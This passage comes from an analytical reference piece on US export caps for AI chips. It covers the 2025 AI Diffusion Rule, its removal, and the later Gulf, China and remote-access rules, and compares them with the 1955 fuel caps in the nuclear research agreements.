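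A country would lose more if its computing capacity stayed the same while the largest clusters elsewhere grew. At 16 bits and 40 percent of peak speed, which is realistic for a well-run cluster, its 790 million TPP amounts to about 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about two months. According to Perkins Coie, 10<sup>26</sup> operations was roughly double what developers had used to train the most advanced models as of early 2025. A country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could thus have matched the leading models of January 2025, though probably not those of 2027.

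### Small orders

BIS allowed buyers neither located nor headquartered in an embargoed country to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House expected most orders to fall within this limit, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations. These orders did not count towards a country's allocation.

With 26.9 million TPP, a buyer would need almost five years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a single exempt order was little help in training a leading model. But thirty buyers using the full exemption would together receive more in one year than their country's three-year allocation. A company could also try to split a large order among several subsidiaries. To guard against abuse, BIS barred sales through distributors under the exemption, required buyers to certify that they were within the limit, and required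 exporters to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s.

### Vetted companies

Large data-centre operators could avoid the country allocation by applying for "validated end user" status. They had to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity, staff and suppliers, and disclose their dealings with governments and armed forces in embargoed countries. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that chips sold to these companies would not count towards the country's total.

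A company from any country that was not embargoed could apply for national status, which gave it a separate allowance in each country where BIS approved it. The allowance rose over time:

| Period | Allowance per company in each country | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 1,582.5 million TPP | 100,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 1,899 million TPP | 120,000 |
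| October to December 2026 | 4,272.75 million TPP | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million TPP | 320,000 |

BIS chose these figures to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. The allowance for early 2026, about 120,000 H100s, is therefore roughly what BIS thought a leading developer needed in early 2025. The company allowance was to grow eightfold over the three years, while the country allocation stayed at 790 million TPP. The country allocation was larger than one vetted company's allowance at the start, but would have been less than a sixth of it by 2027.

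Companies based in the United States or a close ally could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres anywhere except in embargoed countries. They had no fixed TPP limit, but BIS restricted how they could distribute their computing power:

- No more than 25 percent could be outside the United States and its close allies.
- No more than 7 percent could be in any one country in the middle group.
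- A company based in the United States had to keep at least half of its total there.

An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s could put 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with up to 70,000 in any one country. Those 70,000 would exceed the country's entire allocation, and several such companies could build in the same country.

The country cap therefore applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted. A middle-group country with two vetted national companies could have had 640,000 H100s in those companies' data centres by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 in its allocation and any that foreign operators had installed. BIS intended this, writing that the allocations would limit the risk of diversion and encourage companies to qualify for vetted status.

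### The aims of the rule

BIS wanted to keep the most capable AI models, and the clusters needed to train them, away from China and other embargoed countries. It feared these models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Controls on direct sales to China were not enough, because Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where large numbers of chips were going.

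The Biden administration also wanted American companies to supply the rest of the world while keeping what the White House called "frontier training at home". The rule left people in the middle group free to use the most advanced models over the internet. It also required a licence to export the weights of unpublished models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more, since anyone who stole the weights would not need a cluster to train the model.

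The cap on national totals makes sense as a way to limit the damage if vetting fails, and to stop a country in the middle group from training leading models with chips bought by companies that BIS knew little about. Stopping smuggling does not by itself explain the cap, because an importer could send chips to China from within an allocation of 50,000, and vetting guards against this more directly.

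### Objections from companies and allies

*The AI Diffusion Framework* (Harithas 2025) described the rule as a "sweeping, interventionist framework" that had replaced simple restrictions on China and a few other countries. Perkins Coie called the rule's controls and exceptions arguably the most complex BIS had ever issued.

Nvidia, which had an obvious interest in selling more chips, called the rule an overreach that would weaken American competitiveness. Microsoft's objection is harder to dismiss because the company was a likely candidate for universal status, which would have given it an advantage over foreign rivals. Microsoft supported the security standards but opposed the quantity limits, arguing that customers in the middle group would doubt their future supply and turn to China.

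This argument depends on how soon China could supply good alternative chips in large numbers. In early 2025 Chinese manufacturers were struggling to make enough advanced chips for their own market, so few countries could have switched immediately. But governments plan data centres years ahead, and a limit with no published figures beyond 2027 gave them a reason to look for other suppliers.

The European Commission objected that the rule treated some EU members as less trustworthy than others. Goods normally move freely within the EU's single market, but a German company would have needed American permission to move a large cluster to a data centre in Poland. The equal allocations were also hard to defend on grounds of need, since India, with more than 1.4 billion people, received the same amount as Malta.

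### Non-enforcement and removal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced it would not enforce the rule. According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to preserve American dominance in AI. It also objected that the rule would burden companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule did not require exporters to comply until 15 May, so the country caps never stopped a shipment.

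The department promised a replacement. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that the department also warned companies the same day that using certain advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, could violate American export controls. The warning made it riskier for customers to switch to China, which Microsoft had warned they might do.

The AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a rule on "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official agenda had described the withdrawn rule as rescinding parts of the Diffusion Rule. In May GAO concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect, and that the department's announcement that it would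 not enforce it was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

The delay left exporters unsure which older controls still applied. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS had to issue guidance that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company based in an embargoed country, even if its data centre was elsewhere. The requirement still applied because it was older than the AI Diffusion Rule.

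BIS removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, including the controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept two parts. One exempts companies that develop, make or store chips, which keeps supply chains running. The other extends American controls to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, wherever they are going.

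### Chip numbers in the Gulf agreements

After dropping the caps, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments and companies. During President Donald Trump's visit to the Gulf in the week of the May announcement, the United States and the United Arab Emirates presented plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The two governments did not publish a number of chips, but news reports described a preliminary understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies building there.

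If the chips were B200s, 500,000 would amount to 18 billion TPP, almost 23 times the three-year country allocation. But the American companies could have installed many of their chips under universal status, so G42's share is the better comparison. At 100,000 B200s a year, G42 would have 10.8 billion TPP after three years, about twice what a vetted national company could have installed in one country by 2027.

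The first large licences were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 B300-generation chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. At 60,000 TPP per chip, each company's limit is 2.1 billion TPP, which is 2.7 times the old country allocation but only about a third more than the allowance for a vetted company at the end of 2025. The licences limit what these two companies can buy, and the department can approve more without changing a published rule.

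### The January 2026 rule for China

China had been subject to the strictest controls, but in January 2026 BIS relaxed them for some chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of applications for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Bandwidth matters because a chip running a large model often has to wait for data from memory. BIS still presumes denial for chips that reach either limit.

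The rule lists Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes per second, so both limits are just high enough to include it. The B200, at 36,000 TPP, is well above the TPP limit.

A performance ceiling on each chip does not limit a buyer's total computing power, because a cluster can use more of the slower chips. By TPP, 2.3 H200s equal one B200, though they need more electricity and network equipment. BIS therefore also limited quantity. A company can ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers for use in the United States.

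This limit grows with sales to American customers. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, with a combined TPP of 7.9 billion. That is ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed an unvetted country such as India. Each product has its own limit, so sales of the MI325X would be additional. The limit will stop growing once American customers stop buying the older chips.

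The purpose of the limit is partly commercial. Exporters must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. BIS says the conditions are also meant to prevent China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. BIS can still refuse an application that meets every condition.

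The easier policy applies only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to install the same chips in a third country.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company could use chips abroad without owning them by renting time on them. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Data centres in Southeast Asia or the Gulf could therefore serve Chinese customers with chips those customers could not have bought.

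BIS narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that removed the country caps. BIS (2026) stated that the change was meant to stop companies getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in embargoed countries. The rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator cannot import chips for local customers and then freely reassign them to Chinese customers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

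Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. On the same assumptions as before, that many chips would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The threshold is low enough to cover any serious attempt to train a leading model in one place, as well as many smaller uses.

Because customers might spread their work over several sites, BIS also adds together "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as a single system. A Chinese company could still rent just under 12 million TPP at each of fifty separate sites, for a total of nearly 600 million. It could use them to run finished models for its customers, but training one large model across them would be difficult without the kind of links that make BIS count them together. Morrison Foerster advises operators to check whether their sites might count as linked, and suggests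 that companies consider commenting to BIS on the threshold and how it adds sites together.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. Sales to American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports them. All five countries had been in the middle group under the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers there again need permission for large purchases. They no longer face a fixed limit, but they are less certain of approval because they have no allocation within which BIS presumes it.

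### Bills in Congress

Congress may soon put part of this policy into law. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had both passed versions of the annual defence bill by mid-October. In July, lawmakers had begun trying to attach three export-control measures to the bill: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Chow (2026) reported China's objections in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

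On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for including stronger chip restrictions in the defense bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the combined bill within days. Both chambers still have to pass it.

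The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-generation chips, including the B200 and B300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. BIS already has a presumption of denial for these chips, but it can change that policy with a new rule, as it did for the H200 in January. The bill would remove that option while the ban lasted. The ban would set a ceiling on chip quality, but it would not restore a cap on how many chips a country in the old middle group can buy.

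## How far fuel caps and chip caps are alike

The 1955 cap on uranium-235 and the 2025 cap on AI chips both limited how much a country could hold of something the United States dominated, and both included ways for recipients to get more. But a bomb uses up its uranium, and the amount it needs hardly changes over time. Chips can be reused to train one model after another, and the computing needed for each model keeps falling. This comparison is this reference's own, since none of the works discussed below compares the two caps directly.

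### The two caps side by side

| | Fuel under the 1955 research agreements | Chips under the AI Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on quality | 20 percent enrichment | None for the middle group, but a faster chip used up more of the allocation |
| Limit on quantity | 6 kg of U-235 at a time, plus an allowance for cooling fuel | 790 million TPP installed by the end of 2027, plus small orders and sales to vetted companies |
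| Threshold behind the number | Probably the uranium for one small bomb | A lead over the middle group in training advanced models |
| Title | The AEC owned the fuel and leased it | The buyer owned the chips |
| Used material | Went back to the United States | Stayed with the owner |
| Checks on holdings | Annual reports, visits and analysis of returned fuel | Licence totals, exporters' reports and reports from vetted companies |
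| Ways to get more | Show that a reactor needed it or, from 1958, accept stronger inspections | Government assurances or company vetting |

The AEC took three years to move from a flat cap to a general offer of more sensitive fuel in return for stronger inspection. BIS offered a similar exchange from the start and had a recent example to follow. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how the Emirati company G42 obtained Nvidia chips after months of negotiation. G42 had to give up its investments in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and take Microsoft as a partner. Officials wanted a standard procedure to replace such deals.

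The AEC and BIS had different grounds for allowing more. In 1956 the AEC would give Sweden a second six kilograms only if its reactor needed them. BIS looked more at who the buyer was. According to Harithas, companies from the middle group that applied for vetted status would face close scrutiny of their efforts to depend less on Chinese suppliers.

### Limits on quality and on amount

The 1955 agreements set separate limits on enrichment and kilograms. The AI Diffusion Rule combined quality and amount in a single number, TPP, which counts one B200 as 2.3 H100s. This made it closer to Hafstad's draft than to the 1955 agreements. His formula counts a kilogram of uranium at 20 percent enrichment as 3.2 kilograms at 10 percent. Both scales let the recipient choose between a smaller amount of higher quality and a larger amount of lower quality.

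Fuel and chips differ at the low end. No amount of uranium below about 5 percent enrichment can explode, so an enrichment ceiling at that level would work without a quantity cap. Chips have no such cut-off, because a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them. A performance ceiling therefore makes computing more expensive but cannot replace a quantity cap, whereas regulators later thought the 20 percent enrichment ceiling could replace one for uranium.

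The January 2026 rule for China is more like the 1955 pair of limits, since it restricts both the performance of each chip and the number shipped. But the cap on shipments rises with American sales, so unlike the six-kilogram fuel cap, it does not correspond to any particular danger.

### A dominant supplier

Fuel caps and chip caps both limited something that buyers could not easily get elsewhere. In 1955 hardly any country besides the United States could supply enriched uranium. American chip companies were in a comparable position seventy years later. Harithas cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would install 14.3 million faster ones in the United States alone. The Carnegie Endowment adds that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centre abroad with its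 own advanced chips.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that this dominance is temporary, because Chinese companies have strong incentives to catch up. American dominance in reactor fuel was temporary too. By 1980 Iraq was getting highly enriched fuel from France and the Soviet Union, and Argentina later refuelled the American-built reactor in Tehran. But the AEC started relaxing its cap in 1956, long before rival suppliers could have forced it to, so the fuel record cannot show whether a cap speeds up the arrival of competitors.

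It does show that some countries will look for a route that needs nothing from the dominant supplier, as Israel and India did by using natural uranium. Harithas expects countries in the middle group to respond to chip limits by designing simpler chips for particular tasks, sharing computing power within a region, or building on freely downloadable models, many of them Chinese. Sharing computing power would be easier than pooling uranium was in the 1950s, when two countries had to ship it across a border in breach of their agreements. Countries can now combine their computing over a network without moving a chip, though perhaps not efficiently enough to train one large model.

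### Pressure from customers and vendors

American companies and friendly governments resisted both caps. Sweden asked for more fuel a year after the first agreement, and by 1958 manufacturers were struggling to make sound fuel elements at 20 percent enrichment. Nvidia and Oracle lobbied intensely against the chip rule before BIS published it. Oracle, which runs data centres, called it "by far history's worst government technology idea", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Harithas calculated that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably exceed the rule's limit of 7 percent of a company's computing power in any one middle-group country.

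The vendors had more at stake in 2025 than in 1955. American reactor builders did not sell uranium, so the fuel cap restricted the size of the reactors they could offer but not their main product. The chip cap applied directly to Nvidia's main product, and every chip above the limit was a lost sale. The US government also owned the uranium in 1955 and could decline to lease it. In 2025 it had to restrain private companies, which depend on a manufacturer in Taiwan and a machine-maker in the Netherlands.

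Lobbying does not fully explain why the chip cap was dropped before it took effect. The administration changed a week after BIS issued the rule. The rule also had supporters, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Exporters complain about most export controls, so we can learn little about caps in particular from their complaints about both fuel caps and chip caps.

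### A threshold that keeps falling

Hafstad's limit depended on how much U-235 a skilled designer needs for a one-kiloton bomb. The behaviour of neutrons in uranium does not change, and he had already assumed a designer as good as the best of 1954, so the limit could stay the same for decades.

The computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls as developers find better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast, using this relationship:

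C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability score, calculated from its results on many tests. F is the number of operations used in training, k is the gain in score from more computing, and b is the quality of the training methods. To isolate k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation shared training methods. The average k was 0.168. They then found that b had risen by about 0.297 a year among the most capable models.

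If b rises by 0.297, the natural logarithm of F can fall by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77, without changing the score. F then falls by a factor of e<sup>1.77</sup>, or about 6, so a developer needs only about a sixth as much computing each year to reach the same score.

This estimate is very uncertain. The annual reduction could be anywhere from nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which generation of models k is taken from. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three other estimates, which put it at about threefold or fourfold.

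The next table applies two of these rates to the country allocation of about 50,000 H100s. It shows how many H100s would be enough to train, in about two months, a model that would have taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations with January 2025 methods.

| Date | If the requirement falls threefold a year | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| January 2026 | 17,000 | 8,300 |
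| January 2027 | 5,500 | 1,400 |
| January 2028 | 1,800 | 230 |

At the sixfold rate, a buyer could have done this by January 2027 with one exempt order of 1,700 H100s. If the uranium needed for a bomb had fallen at the same rate, the AEC would have had to cut its cap from six kilograms to 28 grams within three years.

The table assumes that the buyer knows the latest methods, but leading companies keep many of theirs secret. It also assumes that the methods work equally well at every scale. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements bring little or no benefit in small training runs and more in large ones. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this. For a country with a small cluster, the threshold may therefore fall more slowly than in the table.

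In December 2026, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed training figures in an article that Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises. Most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. A country's full allocation was enough for training runs of that size, but the country would still have needed Anthropic's methods, which Anthropic used further computing to discover.

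IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, used the finding to warn that a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations can miss capable models. Anthropic had accepted that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10<sup>25</sup>. At a sixfold annual rate, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, so the proposal is hard to dismiss as self-serving.

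Some readers thought the figures weakened the case for any policy based on computing power. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called them bad news for proposed international agreements that would monitor large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied there that their effect depends on how much computing the dangerous capabilities require. He guessed that one of Anthropic's strongest models had taken 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that newer methods had since cut the requirement to a third of that, or 10<sup>26</sup>. A buyer with 1,700 H100s would need almost five years to perform that many. His guesses illustrate how a falling threshold can remain useful while it stays above what unmonitored buyers can assemble.

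It is also unclear which way a chip cap should move. Hafstad needed just one number for fuel because his only aim was to prevent a bomb, but the Biden administration had two aims. To keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach, BIS would have had to lower the cap every year. It could have raised the cap as the largest clusters grew if the aim was to keep the middle group a fixed distance behind the leaders, and it planned to do this for vetted companies. The country allocation was fixed, which suited neither aim for long. Harithas suggested reviewing the limits annually, mainly to reassure countries that the United States was not leaving them further and further behind.

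A measure of ability might stay useful longer than a measure of computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. This number measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, but later training can make the model more capable without changing it. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. An export agency could not use such a measure for a chip cap anyway, because it has to decide before the buyer has trained anything.

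Uranium thresholds can shift too. Fuel enriched to 20 percent became much more dangerous for Iran to have once it had centrifuges. But a country needs years to build an enrichment plant, and inspectors can look for one. A better training method, by contrast, can spread as a published paper or software, and it immediately makes the chips a country already owns more useful.

### Leased fuel and purchased chips

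The AEC's leverage came more from reactors using up their fuel than from its ownership of that fuel. Chips don't need refills, but they do fall behind newer ones. Harithas cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years. At that rate, a chip bought in January 2025 would have about a third of the performance of a new one by the end of 2027. A supplier could idle a reactor within months by cutting off its fuel, whereas a buyer cut off from new chips still has a working cluster that slowly becomes outdated.

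A bomb uses up its uranium, so a cap on a country's stock also limited how many bombs it could have. A cluster can be reused after each training run, so the chip cap limited how fast a country could train models, but not how many it could eventually have. A country that installed its whole allocation in January 2025 could have completed about 18 runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the end of 2027.

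The finished model is also easy to copy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, observe that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop it from spreading, and that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with further training. A chip cap does not affect these copies, except that running a large model for many users also takes a lot of computing power.

The AEC's chemists could check returned fuel for signs of diversion, but a used chip holds no comparable record of its calculations. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre to find out whether any are missing, but cannot tell from the hardware whether they were used to train a prohibited model.

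Finding undeclared chips is harder still. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites Sastry and colleagues' point that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. It also cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who argues that verifying AI agreements may be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance. BIS had not reached that stage in 2025. Vetted companies would have had to report installations and follow disposal procedures, but for other buyers BIS relied mainly on its licensing files and on what exporters and customers told it.

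### Renting from abroad

A reactor's neutrons are useful only at the reactor, though a foreign laboratory can send samples there or buy the isotopes it produces. A government cannot make a bomb from uranium in another country without moving it. Limiting the uranium inside a country's borders therefore limited what its government could do with the material.

Country caps limited the number of chips located in a country, regardless of who used them. Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling, that could power roughly 450,000 chips, or nine times Malaysia's allocation. The real number would be lower because data centres also do ordinary computing, but a tenant this large could have used most of the advanced chips in the country.

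Companies in the middle group could rent too, so an Indian developer short of chips at home might train its model in an American data centre. Harithas points out that a provider might refuse to host a run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, because export controls would apply to the resulting weights unless the developer published them. Below that level, the cap limited the location of a company's computing much more than the amount.

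Renting chips through the cloud is in one way the closest equivalent to the old fuel lease, because the provider keeps the hardware. It can cut off a customer within minutes, whereas the AEC would have had to wait for a shipment of radioactive fuel. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US officials wanted American cloud companies to act as gatekeepers in countries where they feared diversion or Chinese remote access. But the provider has to know who its customer really is, and the customer can download a finished model before anyone objects. By contrast, a country that leased fuel needed a shielded chemical plant to extract bomb material from a used core.

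The November 2026 rule on remote access directly addresses renting by companies from embargoed countries. The fuel agreements had no such clause and did not need one.

### The published arguments over nuclear precedent

Hatz concludes that nuclear history can be useful for AI policy even where the technologies differ. By her account, scholars use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn from failures, and to make ambitious proposals seem thinkable. The works she reviews include O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal modelled on Eisenhower's programme. Participating countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and together restrict non-participants' access to chips and other essential inputs. Hatz mentions no study of the fuel caps in the research agreements.

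Her conclusion is reasonable, but the review is weak evidence that the analogy leads to better policy. She included only works that explicitly use the nuclear case to advise on AI, so most of the writers had already decided it was worth using. The review shows how they use the comparison, but not whether someone who followed their advice would do better than someone who had studied aviation or medicines instead.

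AI Frontiers takes the opposite view, arguing that nuclear-style proposals divert effort from practical standards for particular uses of AI. One of its reasons is that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but reports of large-scale smuggling to China suggest that smugglers can evade even tight controls.

Harithas criticises the rule overall, but he describes a rationale for country caps that partly answers this objection. Officials could not police every buyer, so they tried to reduce the worldwide surplus of chips that might be smuggled to China. But the caps were loose for that purpose. More than 100 countries were in the middle group, and their allocations together came to over five million H100s. The caps would have reduced the surplus in busy markets such as Malaysia, but a smuggler could have looked for a front company in a country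 with most of its allocation unused.

With the fuel cap, the AEC was worried mainly about what the recipient itself might do, whereas recipients of chips were often only possible go-betweens. Fifty thousand smuggled H100s would have added little to the total computing power of a country as large as China, so a national cap close to that number did not correspond to any clear level of danger.

AI Frontiers makes a stronger argument about value. A country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even a crude one changes its position, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. The AEC had a natural place to set its limit, below the amount of uranium needed for a bomb, but BIS had no such threshold because half as many chips still do half as much computing. BIS could have found one if a specific danger, such as a model that helps non-experts make a biological weapon, appeared only above a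 certain amount of training. Even then, better methods would keep changing that amount.

Klyman and Piliero accept that bombs and advanced models both depend on finite physical inputs. They say the main difference is that nuclear technology has "hard lines" between peaceful and military uses, and that enrichment to bomb grade has no peaceful purpose. But civilian research reactors ran on weapon-grade uranium for decades, and it took years of engineering and political pressure to establish the line at 20 percent enrichment. AI has no comparable line today, but that doesn't prove engineers could never develop one.

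Most of the 1955 research agreements had the same six-kilogram limit, whereas the chip rule openly ranked allies, with almost two dozen NATO members in the middle group by the Carnegie Endowment's count. Hatz cites Boudreaux's lesson from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and Boudreaux warns that rivals will not see AI proposals with a similar effect as fair. The European Commission's objection to the chip rule showed that friendly governments had the same complaint.

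Carl Robichaud, who helps lead the nuclear programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy, is more optimistic. He argues in the magazine Asterisk that weak first rules can become stronger after warning signs, as controls on nuclear exports did after India's 1974 test. He also thinks computing power is probably the best point of control for AI, though he acknowledges that observers cannot easily tell good uses from bad ones. The enrichment ceiling fits his account, since it returned after India's test and later became law, but the quantity cap does not fit because the United States never restored it for research fuel.
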